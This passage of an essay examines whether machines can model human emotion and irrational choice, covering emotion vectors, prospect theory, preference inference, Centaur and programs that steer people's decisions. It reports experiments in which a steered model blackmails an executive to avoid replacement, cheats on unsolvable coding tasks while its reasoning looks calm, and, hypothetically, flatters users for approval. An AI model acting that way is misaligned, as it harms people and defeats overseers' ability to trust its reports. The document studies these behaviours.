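Identifying which of eight emotions a scene conveyed was slightly harder. Performance was 1% to 7% lower than on passages with emotion words, and the larger models had the smallest drops. Keeman also copied activity from passages with emotion words into a model while it processed scenes without them. This made it easier to identify the emotion in the scene, even when the copied activity came from a passage about a different emotion. The copied activity apparently carried a general signal that something emotional was happening.

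A single author wrote the scenes that gave perfect results, so those results call for some caution. A classifier may also find information that the model never uses. *Do LLMs “Feel”?* addresses this second problem by changing the parts of a model that produce emotional language. The study, which also kept emotion words out of its texts, traced six basic emotions to particular components of a small Llama model. Adjusting these components made the model express the intended emotion over 99% of the time, without a prompt asking for it. This result concerns the emotions a model expresses, not those it detects in others, but all three studies are evidence against the idea that models respond only to emotion words.

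To understand a person, a model must also track who feels what. Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude represents the current speaker's emotions separately from the other party's. When a user wrote that AI made her nervous, the "loving" vector became more active just before Claude's reply. Across eight such messages, vector activity at the end of the user's message was only weakly related to activity as the reply began. The activity as the reply began predicted the reply's emotional tone well.

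### What happens when researchers change the activity

A vector might be active without affecting anything. To check, researchers can add a scaled copy of it to the model's activity at one layer while the model runs, which is called *steering*. At a strength of 0.05, the added vector is 5% as long as the model's typical activity at that layer.

Sofroniew and colleagues first tested whether steering changes what Claude prefers. They had the model choose between every pair of 64 activities, which ranged from being trusted with something important to helping to defraud elderly people. They converted the choices into Elo scores, which are chess ratings that give more credit for beating a strong opponent. Then they steered the model, at a strength of 0.5, on the words describing half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and the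 "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual chess scale, an activity that gained 212 points would win about 77% of its comparisons with a previously equal rival.

This shows that the vectors affect the model's choices, but not that the model was in a better mood. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model reads about formatting spreadsheets might work like rewriting the option to sound blissful, which would make anyone more likely to choose it.

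In another experiment, the model played Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns from the company's emails that a new AI system will soon replace it, and that Kyle, the executive in charge of the change, is having an affair. The researchers counted how often the model blackmailed Kyle, steering with one vector at a time:

| Steering at a strength of 0.05 | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
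| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% |

Steering the model towards either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common, so the effect doesn't depend only on whether the mood is good or bad. Moderate anger made blackmail more common, but under extreme anger the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage over Kyle.

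The researchers used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version was too likely to treat the scenario as a test. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, adds that the released model rarely blackmails anyone. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how the vectors work than about how the released model behaves.

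The vectors can also affect behaviour without any sign in the text. On programming tasks that had no honest solution, changing the "desperate" vector from −0.1 to +0.1 raised the rate of cheating from about 5% to about 70%. In one example, the model cheated while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical.

### Functional emotions and their critics

Sofroniew and colleagues say that Claude has *functional emotions*, meaning that it behaves in ways modelled on people under the influence of an emotion, and that its representations of emotion concepts help produce this behaviour. They stress that this doesn't imply that Claude feels anything.

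The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, think that even this claims too much. In their view, emotions interpret a situation and reorganise how someone responds to it, which doesn't require a body or conscious feelings. Fear, for example, narrows people's attention and speeds up their decisions about threats. Claude, by contrast, processes every token through the same fixed series of steps, whichever vectors are active. They conclude that Claude has learned emotion concepts, which influence its output as any other feature of the context would.

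They see some evidence that Claude interprets situations, but they object that its representations are too uniform. Human fear has no consistent pattern in the brain, so a consistent "afraid" vector seems to them closer to the meaning of a word than to an emotion. This objection seems weaker than their point about reorganisation, because averaging over 1,200 stories produces a single vector however much the stories differ. The vector's existence is therefore little evidence of how uniform the separate episodes are.

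Whether emotion vectors reorganise the model's processing remains partly open, because Sofroniew and colleagues didn't measure whether Claude's attention narrows. In a language model, "attention" means how much each token draws on earlier ones. This depends on the model's activity, so steering might well change it, even though the model always runs the same series of steps. The angry model's failure to use its leverage may reflect disrupted planning, but a model that was merely good at writing about furious people would probably have done the same.

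Human emotions also last longer than most activity in Claude's emotion vectors. A person who gets terrible news is still sad while reading a cheerful sentence a minute later. The vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, even if it belongs to a character in a story. The researchers tried to find a lasting emotional state by training a classifier on dialogues in which speakers hid their feelings or talked about something else. It did well on similar dialogues, but in ordinary documents it picked out passages with little emotional content. Claude may not need a lasting state, since it can look back at the earlier text whenever an emotion becomes relevant again. Goldenberg and Gross would accept that a machine has emotions if researchers found a sustained reorganisation of its processing, but nobody has found that in Claude.

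Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, accepts that models have a limited kind of emotional organisation but suggests that they may simply have inherited the relations among fear, anger and shame from human writing. Steering can't rule this out, because strengthening a concept that helps a model predict text will also change the text it produces. Internal activity that changes with the model's own history and circumstances would be better evidence that it has emotions of its own.

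For Zare, shame requires a self with a past and a standing that it could lose. The investor boasted about his share at a family party, and he will see the same relatives again. Claude can represent all of this without being in such a situation itself. A concept of shame learned from people's writing may be exactly what Claude needs to understand him, but it is not evidence that Claude feels shame.

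### Anger as a judgement

All of this assumes that having an emotion takes more than making a judgement, which some philosophers deny. Vaidya (2024), in *Can machines have emotions?*, argues against the common view that machines can't have emotions because they can't feel. His main example is anger. Suppose that a colleague has wronged you, and you use breathing exercises and meditation to calm yourself before a meeting. Your pulse slows and the angry feeling fades, but you still judge that he wronged you, and you may act on that judgement later. Vaidya's argument is roughly this:

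1. If a feeling or a bodily state were essential to anger, you could not lose it and still be angry.
2. People can calm both the feeling and the body while they remain angry.
3. Neither the feeling nor the bodily state is therefore essential to anger, which leaves the judgement.

Vaidya argues that a machine could be angry without feeling if it could make the right judgement, but he thinks that rage, sympathy and compassion do require feeling. His argument concerns future machines with general intelligence, which could reason from their judgements and act on them, and he doesn't claim that today's chatbots are angry.

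A critic could reply that once you are completely calm, you are no longer angry and merely believe that your colleague wronged you. Vaidya accepts that his view allows for anger without any feeling, and he sees this as an advantage. But his second premise assumes that the calm person is still angry, which the critic denies. Ordinary language gives him some support, since a woman can truthfully say that she has been angry with her brother for years, even at a moment when she feels nothing. Even so, she would probably feel something if he walked in. A machine that could never feel anything would lack that tendency as well as the feeling.

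Other philosophers say that a language model only predicts text and so makes no judgements at all. Vaidya replies that machines may understand things differently from people. If so, a language model might still make judgements of some kind, but this doesn't show that those judgements would be enough for anger.

The hardest cases for Vaidya's view are emotions that conflict with what a person believes. Someone on a high bridge may know that it is safe and still be terrified. If fear is a judgement, she seems to judge both that she is in danger and that she isn't. Vaidya answers that she has only the feelings that usually go with fear, not fear itself. That is hard to accept, because most people would say that she is afraid and that her fear is irrational. A similar view of shame would imply that the investor wasn't ashamed if he squirmed at the idea of selling but knew that nobody would think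 less of him for it.

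## Whether human irrationality can be modelled

Irrational fear can be predictable. Anyone who has seen a person terrified on a high bridge she knows to be safe can predict that she will probably be terrified on the next one too.

Noise is harder to model because it follows no pattern. If 70 out of 100 investors keep a losing share, a program that always predicts "keep" is right 70% of the time. If each investor decided by tossing a coin instead, no program would be right more than half the time on average, however much data it had about them. It could predict only that about half would sell.

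### The investor's choice in numbers

The best-known model of systematic error in choice is *prospect theory*. The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky proposed it in *Prospect Theory* (1979) as an alternative to the standard economic account, in which people care about how much they will have in the end. In prospect theory, people care instead about gains and losses from a reference point, which for the investor is presumably the 100 he paid.

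A formula converts each gain or loss into a subjective value. With the parameters from Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, which researchers still treat as standard, it is:

v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain of x

v(−x) = −2.25 · x^0.88 for a loss of x

The exponent is below 1, so each additional unit matters a little less than the one before, which is called *diminishing sensitivity*. The 2.25 means a loss counts for more than twice as much as an equal gain, which is *loss aversion*.

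Suppose that the investor's share, now at 60, is equally likely to recover to 100 or to fall to 15. Its average future price is 57.5, so he would do better to sell. But the formula ranks the options the other way round:

- Selling is a certain loss of 40, with a value of −2.25 × 40^0.88, or about −57.8.
- Holding gives him an even chance of losing nothing or losing 85. Its value is half of −2.25 × 85^0.88, or about −56.1.

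Holding looks better because a loss of 85 feels less than twice as bad as a loss of 40, even though it is more than twice as large.

The formula also explains why he sells his winners. If a share he bought at 100 is now at 140, and is equally likely to fall back to 100 or rise to 185, he would gain 2.5 on average by holding. But selling has a value of 40^0.88, or about 25.7, and holding has a value of only 24.9, so he sells.

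The full theory also replaces probabilities with decision weights, which are usually lower than the probabilities except when the probabilities are small. A 50% chance of a further loss therefore gets a weight below 0.5, which makes holding the losing share look even better.

Loss aversion does not affect whether the investor sells the losing share, because the factor of 2.25 multiplies the value of both options. It would matter if he compared outcomes with 60 instead of 100. Selling would then be worth 0, while holding would give him an even chance of gaining 40 or losing 45, worth about −19, so he would sell. Even with the same parameters, his choice depends on which price he uses for comparison, and a brokerage can only guess that price.

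The parameters also vary. Brown, Imai and colleagues pooled 607 estimates of loss aversion from 150 articles and found an average of 1.955, a little below the standard figure. *Meta-Analysis of Prospect Theory Parameters* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) examined 812 estimates from 166 papers. The averages fitted the theory, but results differed vastly between studies, and the best predictors of a study's result were how it ran the experiment and measured the answers. A program that uses the average parameters may therefore predict how most investors tend to choose but be badly wrong about an individual investor.

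### Adding noise to the model

Taken literally, these formulas imply that everyone with the same parameters and the same reference point makes the same choice every time. Modellers usually allow for inconsistency with the *softmax* rule, in which the probability of choosing an option rises with the exponential of its value:

P(hold) = exp(β · V_hold) / [exp(β · V_hold) + exp(β · V_sell)]

The rule's single parameter, β, measures how closely choices follow values. When β is 0, the investor chooses at random. With the values above, he holds the share 70% of the time if β is 0.5 and 97% of the time if β is 2. The rule also captures people's tendency to make more mistakes when two options are close in value.

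The rule cannot capture a bias, though. Suppose a modeller assumes that the investor cares only about money, so that holding is worth 57.5 and selling 60. The rule then predicts that he will hold less than half the time, whatever the value of β. To raise the prediction to 70% with β at 0.5, the modeller has to add about 4.2 to the value of holding, as though the investor enjoyed owning the share. A program that treats people as rational apart from some noise will mistake a repeated error for a preference, a problem Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) warn about in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

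### What he wants and how he errs

But perhaps the investor really does enjoy owning the share. Armstrong and Mindermann show that an observer can't tell from his behaviour alone, even if the observer knows what he would do in every possible situation.

They divide a person into two parts. The *reward function* specifies how much the person wants each outcome, and the *planner* is whatever turns those wants into actions, including any biases. Together they produce the *policy*, which is what the person does in each situation. An observer sees only the policy and has to work out the other two. At least three accounts fit the investor:

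| Account | What he wants | How he chooses | What a helper should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss-averse | More money | Weighs gains and losses as in prospect theory | Sell the losing share |
| Contented | To keep losing shares and sell winning ones | Picks whatever he wants most | Leave his account alone |
| Perverse | Less money | Reverses his wishes, then weighs gains and losses as in prospect theory | Give his money away |

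All three men keep the share at 60 and sell the one at 140. The loss-averse man does so for the reasons already given, and the contented man because he likes doing so. The perverse man wants to be poorer, but his planner reverses this wish before applying the same formula, so the two reversals cancel out. Similarly, changing the sign of both β and the values in the softmax rule leaves every probability unchanged.

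Observing the investor in a new situation would not separate the two accounts. If he inherited a losing share and sold it at once, he would evidently not enjoy owning every losing share, but someone could amend the contented account to say that he enjoys owning only the ones he chose himself. Some version of that account will always fit, because for any reward function there is a possible planner that ignores it and produces the observed behaviour anyway.

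The amended version sounds contrived, and scientists normally prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help. They measure the simplicity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that can generate it, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Every account that fits must reproduce the whole policy, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself.
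2. The contented account needs only a few extra lines, which assign a reward to whatever the policy prescribes and then choose the action with the highest reward. It is therefore close to the shortest possible.
3. The perverse account is about as short as the loss-averse one, since it adds only two reversals.
4. A realistic account of someone's biases has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large each mistake is. The policy doesn't contain this information, so the program must be longer.

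A preference for simplicity therefore favours the contented account over the loss-averse one, and it can't rule out the perverse one. The fourth step is the least secure, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. Prospect theory takes up only two lines, but it doesn't reproduce everything a real person does. In one experiment they cite, an irrelevant number influenced what people would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human error would need many such details.

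The obvious reply is to make assumptions about people, as Armstrong and Mindermann themselves recommend. They point out that people constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and often agree, so people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observing behaviour. One might be that people rarely want the opposite of what they pursue, which rules out the perverse investor. Another might be that what someone paid in the past shouldn't affect what he wants now, which counts against the contented investor. But such assumptions can be wrong, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently.

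The investor's wife can also ask him what he wants. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng et al., 2025) mentions recent programs that infer people's goals from what they say as well as what they do. Speech is extremely useful evidence, but it is also behaviour. A man who wanted to be poor, but whose planner reversed all his wishes, would say that he wanted to be rich. The wife can rely on the investor's answer only if she assumes that people usually mean what they say about their goals. That is much safer than assuming that they are rational, although his explanation for keeping the share may still be wrong.

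Someone who only wants to predict the investor can use whichever of the three accounts is most convenient, because they all imply the same actions. So can a program that steers his choices. A helper has to choose between them, because helping means changing the outcome. If it wrongly treats him as contented, he loses 2.5 on average, and if it wrongly treats him as perverse, he loses everything. Without assumptions, the helper has no safe choice. Whatever it does, the result would fall short of the best available, under some possible reward function, by at least half as much as the worst mistake it could have made would.

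This obstacle differs from the one in the first premise because it would remain even if someone had transcribed the investor's behaviour perfectly. His wife faces it too, and she overcomes it with assumptions she shares with him. A language model may learn many of the same assumptions from text in which people call one another greedy, stubborn or foolish.

### Centaur

Prospect theory covers choices between risky options, but not how people learn, remember or explore. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) presents Centaur, a single model intended to cover all of these.

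The researchers first collected Psych-101, a set of transcripts from 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 people made over 10 million choices. In one example, a person chooses 3 points for certain over an 80% chance of 4 points, even though the gamble is worth 3.2 points on average. The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, to predict the choices in these transcripts. They left the original model's parameters unchanged and trained only a small added set, equal to 0.15% of the total.

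They tested Centaur on people whose data they had kept out of the training, and on experiments that differed from those in Psych-101. The score depends on how much probability the model gave to what each person actually did, and lower is better:

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
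| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Gambling task with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | Not tested |

The scores in the first row mean that Centaur typically gave about 64% probability to the choice a person made, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialised models. This lead on any one choice is modest, but Centaur did better than the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers compared them. It also predicted people's moves in economic games with 64% accuracy but an artificial player's with only 35%, so it seems to have learned something specific to people.

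Critics doubted that Centaur had learned the right thing. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu found that much of its advantage over specialised models came from patterns in the order of people's choices, such as a tendency to repeat the last one. It outperformed those models even without a description of the task, but did worse than they did in other tests when it couldn't see a person's earlier choices.

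Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, went further and replaced the instructions with a false one telling Centaur always to answer "J". Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks tested. They concluded that it doesn't truly understand instructions. But people in the transcripts were plainly not pressing J every time, so a sensible observer would have ignored the instruction too. Centaur also did better with the real instructions than with the false one, so it was making some use of the real ones.

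Habits such as repeating a choice are real regularities in human behaviour, and a model that has learned them has some predictive understanding. But they are little help in predicting what the investor will do if he is deciding for the first time whether to sell at a loss.

A more serious criticism is that Centaur behaves less like a person when it has no human choices to follow. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) tested it on a game with two slot machines. One paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the payout rates swapped after 50 rounds. Predicting that a typical player will repeat their last choice would be right in most rounds, but a player who always did so would never change machines after the swap. When Centaur played by itself, it adapted only weakly, and in some runs it never switched. The original Llama model, which was worse at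 predicting people's choices, adapted more convincingly.

The two teams disagree about how closely Centaur matches people on another slot-machine task. Binz and colleagues reported that it earned about as many points as people and explored in a similar way. Namazova and colleagues found that it failed to reproduce the main effect the task was designed to measure, which is that people explore more when they have more rounds left.

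Other critics say that even perfect predictions wouldn't explain anything. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that Centaur lacks the most basic limits of a human mind and so behaves implausibly in simple tests. Science (2025) reported that critics pointed to its ability to recall far more digits than people can and to respond at superhuman speed. The cognitive scientist Olivia Guest told The New York Times (2025) that prediction was "a red herring" here, because the researchers had built Centaur without a theory of how the mind works. Marcel Binz, who led the project, agreed that Centaur doesn't yet provide such a theory.

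Centaur has helped researchers find a better explanation of people's choices in at least one case. People in an experiment chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, generated the explanation that people pick the product with more good ratings and follow the most reliable expert if there is a tie. Binz and colleagues examined the choices that Centaur predicted correctly and this rule didn't, and noticed that people sometimes sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. They changed the rule to a weighted mixture of counting good ratings and following the most reliable expert, which fitted the data about as well as Centaur did.

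### What ordinary language models expect of people

Most people who want a prediction will ask an ordinary assistant, not Centaur. In work first released in 2024, Liu and colleagues had several language models predict people's choices in 9,831 pairs of gambles. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the option that paid more on average, while people's real choices correlated at only 0.48 with that option. Its predictions evidently greatly overestimated how rational people are. When the researchers asked it to predict monkeys' choices instead, its predictions were closer to what the human participants had chosen.

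People, like the models, tend to overestimate how rationally others choose. In a second test, the models saw which set of objects someone had chosen and inferred what that person liked. GPT-4o's inferences had a correlation of 0.97 with those of human judges. The models may have learned how people think about each other's choices rather than how people choose.

Those models are now old, but newer ones still have the problem. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested several families of open models on a larger collection of experiments, with 208,021 participants. Models that had only learned to predict text became better at predicting people's responses with each generation. The further training that turns them into assistants made them worse at this, and the loss grew from 0.02 standard deviations in the Qwen2 models to 0.16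 in Qwen3.5. These effects are small, but they were in the same direction in almost every comparison.

The likely reason is that developers reward assistants for correct answers, while people often rely on rules of thumb that lead to wrong ones. The assistants' answers also vary less than people's, but that can't be the whole explanation, because their most likely answer matched people's responses less often too. Telling a model a participant's age, nationality or questionnaire answers made almost no difference. Training on human choices helped, and Centaur improved by an average of 0.28 standard deviations on tasks it had not seen.

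Two other studies looked at how models choose for themselves. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models gave more human-like answers in tasks about preferences, but often gave rational answers in tasks about beliefs. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) compared successive OpenAI models with people in a gambling task. The newer models took more risks, as people do, but they gave losses less weight than equal gains and chose less randomly than people. A model that isn't loss-averse might still predict loss aversion in people. Neither study tested this, so it remains unclear whether the newest assistants still overestimate how rational people are when predicting their choices.

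A language model can help predict people's choices by supplying information to an established model of decision-making. In *Computational Analysis of 100K Choice Dilemmas*, Bhatia, van Baal and colleagues (2025) collected real dilemmas, mostly from a Reddit advice forum, and had GPT-3.5 list the advantages and disadvantages of each option. Human judges considered about 90% of these accurate. A second program scored them on 207 attributes, such as money, safety and loyalty, and the decision-making model used the scores to predict what people would choose. Its predictions were better than those based on the raw text or on people's demographics and personalities.

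Dreyfus doubted that a programmer could list in advance everything that might matter to a person. Here nobody had to, because the language model identified the relevant considerations from a description of each situation. But it could use only what the writer had mentioned. If the investor asked the forum whether the market was likely to recover, but didn't mention the family party where he had boasted about the share, the model's list might not include his shame.

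## Whether a machine must understand people to exploit them

A brokerage that wanted the investor to keep his share might not need to know about the family party. It could have a machine show different messages to different customers, count how many sold afterwards, and keep the message after which the fewest sold. According to the third premise, a machine cannot use what it cannot understand, so this should work only if someone at the brokerage has the understanding that the machine lacks. The premise is easiest to test on machines simple enough that we can list everything they store about a person.

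### Two penny-matching machines

In the game of matching pennies, two players each secretly choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. Someone who chooses at random will win about half the time, whatever the opponent does, but people are bad at choosing at random.

An American radio programme demonstrated this by accident in 1937, when it invited listeners to try to receive random sequences by telepathy. According to Poundstone's *You Don't Need ESP to Predict Behavior*, the psychologist Louis Goodfellow found he could predict the listeners' guesses. When he asked people to make up a sequence of five coin tosses, 78% began with heads. The radio audience sent in HHTHT almost thirty times as often as TTTTT, although a coin is equally likely to produce either.

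In the early 1950s David Hagelbarger, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, built a machine that played matching pennies against people. According to the abstract of his paper, *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot*, a telephone company served large numbers of people whose needs kept changing, so a computer that adjusted to them would be valuable. The machine won 5,218 of the 9,795 plays he recorded, or about 53%.

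His colleague Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, then built a simpler machine with about half as many relays, which are electrical switches. Boing Boing's *Can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023) reprints his description of it. The machine tries to guess the player's choice, and the player wins if it guesses wrong. Before each guess, it looks up three facts:

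1. whether the player won or lost the play before last
2. whether the player then made the same choice again or a different one
3. whether the player won or lost that time

These facts give eight possible situations. For each one, the machine stores whether the player repeated or changed their previous choice the last two times it occurred. If the player did the same thing both times, the machine predicts that they will do it again. Otherwise it guesses at random.

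Suppose that a visitor named Ruth tends to repeat her choice after a win and change it after a loss. Her first ten plays might go like this:

| Play | Situation | Ruth's choice | Machine's guess | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None yet | Heads | Tails (random) | Ruth |
| 2 | None yet | Heads | Heads (random) | Machine |
| 3 | Won, same, lost | Tails | Heads (random) | Ruth |
| 4 | Lost, different, won | Tails | Tails (random) | Machine |
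| 5 | Won, same, lost | Heads | Tails (random) | Ruth |
| 6 | Lost, different, won | Heads | Heads (random) | Machine |
| 7 | Won, same, lost | Tails | Tails (predicted) | Machine |
| 8 | Lost, different, lost | Heads | Tails (random) | Ruth |
| 9 | Lost, different, won | Heads | Heads (predicted) | Machine |
| 10 | Won, same, lost | Tails | Tails (predicted) | Machine |

Ruth wins three of the first six plays, as anyone might against random guesses. Just before play 7, she has won, repeated her choice and lost. The last two times this happened, she changed her choice, so the machine predicts that she will switch from heads to tails, and she does. All three of its predictions are correct.

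If Ruth responded differently once in that situation, the two stored responses would no longer match and the machine would go back to guessing. A player who knew the rule could do even better by responding the same way twice and then doing the opposite. According to Mother Jones' *How Understanding Randomness Will Give You Mind-Reading Powers* (2014), Shannon was the only person tested who could beat his machine.

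Shannon titled his memo "A Mind-Reading (?) Machine", and the question mark seems right. In the memo's opening, quoted in LiteratePrograms' *Mind reading machine (AWK)*, he wrote that the machine played more like Edgar Allan Poe than like John von Neumann, who had analysed the game mathematically. In Poe's story "The Purloined Letter", a schoolboy wins a similar game by copying his opponent's expression and waiting to see what thoughts or feelings come to him, which is a simple example of what simulation theory describes. Shannon's machine can't use this method because it has no face or feelings, but it wins using sixteen stored responses.

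The same method works on opponents that aren't human. Engineers at Bell Laboratories connected the two machines and let them play thousands of games, and Shannon's won by about 55 to 45. Breazu, Volovici and colleagues (2020) simulated the contest in *On Hagelbarger’s and Shannon’s matching pennies playing machines*, and Shannon's machine won an average of 55.8 plays out of 100. They also wrote a program that looked for longer patterns, and it beat both machines. Winning at this game evidently requires a pattern in the opponent's play, whether the opponent is a person or a machine.

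A program can exploit people's habits with little understanding of human nature, though people sometimes notice. In *Humans fail to outwit adaptive rock, paper, scissors opponents* (Brockbank and Vul, 2021), 194 students each played 300 rounds of the game against one of eight programs, which exploited different habits. The simplest programs kept only three counts, such as how often the player repeated a move. Students noticed what some of these were doing and exploited them in return. The most complex programs kept 27 counts, for example of what the player chose after each combination of the last two moves. They reliably beat the students, who couldn't change the habits these programs exploited.

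None of these programs *uses* people in the sense relevant to the third premise, because none is designed to change what people do. Like the trading strategy that profits from reluctant sellers, the programs benefit from habits people already have.

### A program trained to steer choices

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built a program that changes what people do. In their first task, a person chooses between two squares 100 times, and a smiling or sad face shows whether each choice has earned a cent. Before each choice, the program sets which squares will pay, to make the person prefer one of them, the target. It must assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the session, so it can't simply assign more to the target.

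The researchers trained the program in three steps:

1. They fitted a small neural network to the choices of 484 people who had done the task earlier. Given a person's choices and rewards so far, the network estimates how likely each square is to be the next choice.
2. They stopped changing the network and trained a second program against it. This program placed the rewards and scored a point whenever the network chose the target. Trial and error made high-scoring placements more common.
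3. They ran the second program on 157 new people. The network followed each person's choices and supplied the second program with a running summary of them.

The new people chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect if the two squares were rewarded equally often. The second program had learned to steer them by practising on an imitation of people.

The researchers worked out its tactics by watching simulated sessions. If the target is the left square, the program first rewards it several times in a row, until the person settles on it. It then assigns rewards to the right square while she is choosing the left, which uses them up without her seeing them. An occasional reward is enough to keep her on the left. If she tries the right, she usually finds nothing, and the program rewards the left more often for a while to bring her back.

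The program also exploits people's habit of alternating. Someone who tries the right square and gets nothing tends to go back to the left on the next choice, so the program puts a reward on the right for that choice, and the person misses it without knowing it was there.

In a second task, people had to press a key when they saw a common signal and hold back when they saw a rare one. The program could change only the order of the signals. People averaged 9.5 errors in 350 trials when the order was random and 11.7 when the program chose it. The program placed more of the rare signals towards the end, when people were more likely to make mistakes. This version received no information about the person it was playing against, so it relied entirely on how people tend to behave.

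The third task was a ten-round trust game. In each round, a person received 20 units and decided how many to invest. The experimenters tripled the investment and passed it to the program, which acted as trustee and chose how much to return. When the researchers trained the program to earn as much as possible, it repaid generously at first, then sharply cut its repayments and returned nothing in the last round. If someone invested very little early on, it sometimes sent back 75% to encourage a larger investment. Confidence tricksters do much the same, but they presumably know they are winning someone's trust.

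The same method can also make outcomes fairer. When the researchers trained another version to equalize the two players' total earnings, the gap between them shrank. If a person invested 10 units, this version typically returned about 30% of the tripled amount, which left each side with roughly 20 units.

Dezfouli and colleagues used a tiny network to stand in for people. They considered versions with three to ten units, while a language model has billions of adjustable numbers. George, Iyer and colleagues later modelled such choices with only four units in *Attractor Inversion*. They found that manipulation in the two-option task changed how people responded to getting no reward, but not how they responded to getting one. A person's ordinary pattern of choices also predicted their susceptibility, with a correlation of −0.60 between the measure of that pattern and the disruption manipulation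 caused. A program might therefore be able to pick out easy targets before it tries to influence anyone.

### Psychology against mathematics

Dezfouli and colleagues took their first task from a competition announced in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019). Entrants had to bias people's choices between two options over 100 trials, with 25 rewards for each option. They could rely on psychological principles, such as the strength of first impressions, or on a mathematical model of choice. They submitted a fixed list of rewards in the *static* track and a program that could respond to each person's choices in the *dynamic* track.

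The organisers tested the entries on 3,521 people. The best-performing ones were:

| Entry | Track | Basis | Choices of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| RaCaS | Dynamic | Psychological principle | 69.8% |
| CATIE | Static | Mathematical model | About 65% |
| Fixed schedule by the RaCaS team | Static | Psychological principles | About 64% |

The figure for CATIE is an estimate. In *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) compared the two versions of their program RaCaS with the best static schedule, and the differences imply that the static schedule scored about 65%.

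Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025) explains that Ori Plonsky and Ido Erev designed CATIE (Contingent Average, Trend, Inertia and Exploration) to combine several behavioural tendencies in one model. Roughly, people consider what brought rewards in similar circumstances, follow apparent trends, repeat choices out of habit and sometimes try the other option to see what happens. CATIE turns these tendencies into numbers, so a computer can search for the list of rewards that should bias people most.

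Its main mathematical rival was *Q-learning*, a standard model that contains much less psychology. In a simple version, a person keeps an estimate Q of what an option is worth and adjusts it after each result r:

Q_new = Q_old + α(r − Q_old)

In Q-learning, a reward always makes an option more attractive. If the old estimate of the option's value is 0.5, the learning rate α is 0.2 and the option pays 1, the new estimate is 0.6. But *Learning in settings with partial feedback and the wavy recency effect*, an analysis of many learning experiments, found that a good outcome can make people less likely to choose the best option on the next few occasions. A gambler who has just won might suspect that the slot machine won't pay out again so soon. CATIE can accommodate such reactions, and the schedule based on it did significantly better than those based on Q-learning.

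Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein conclude in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025) that mathematical models were the most successful way to shape behaviour in the task. That seems too strong. Their conclusion apparently concerns the static track, and *Behind RaCaS*, an account by a member of the RaCaS team, reports that the team's intuitive schedule in that track did not score significantly worse than the winner. RaCaS, a dynamic-track entry whose designers started from a hunch, scored higher than every other entry in either track.

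Colleagues who tried the team's early schedules kept saying they had worked out the logic, so the team wondered whether people would stick with an option because it gave them a pattern to follow. RaCaS therefore rewards every second choice of the target, then every third, fourth and fifth, before the intervals shorten again. If the person tries the other option, the pattern stops until they commit to the target again.

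Following the pattern cost people money. Under RaCaS, those who divided their choices fairly evenly earned an average of 28 cents, while the rest earned 24.6. The lower earners had probably noticed a real regularity, but its purpose was to keep them from looking elsewhere.

RaCaS may have won because its designers understood something about people and the program carried out their plan. But the program of Dezfouli and colleagues achieved a bias of 70% on the same task without being given the information that people like patterns or trust first impressions. The two programs played against different people, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but there is no sign that lacking this information hurt the second program's performance much. This weakens whatever support RaCaS's success gives to the third premise.

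CATIE's entry is an even odder case because it influenced people through a list of rewards fixed in advance. The list doesn't predict or understand anything, but it can still steer people because its designers used a predictive model to help choose it.

### Training on approval

In *Computers and Automata*, published the same year as his mind-reading memo, Shannon listed several ways a machine might learn to play games, including "teaching" by approval or disapproval. Developers of language models now do something similar when they train models on people's ratings. This gives a chatbot useful information about what people want, but it also rewards any reply people approve of, whether or not it helps them.

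Suppose the investor asks a brokerage's chatbot about his share. One reply recommends selling because the reasons for buying it no longer hold. Another praises his patience and tells him that great investors ignore the crowd. If customers like him give the second kind of reply more thumbs-up ratings, training on those ratings will make it more common, even if no engineer decided to flatter people who are ashamed of a loss.

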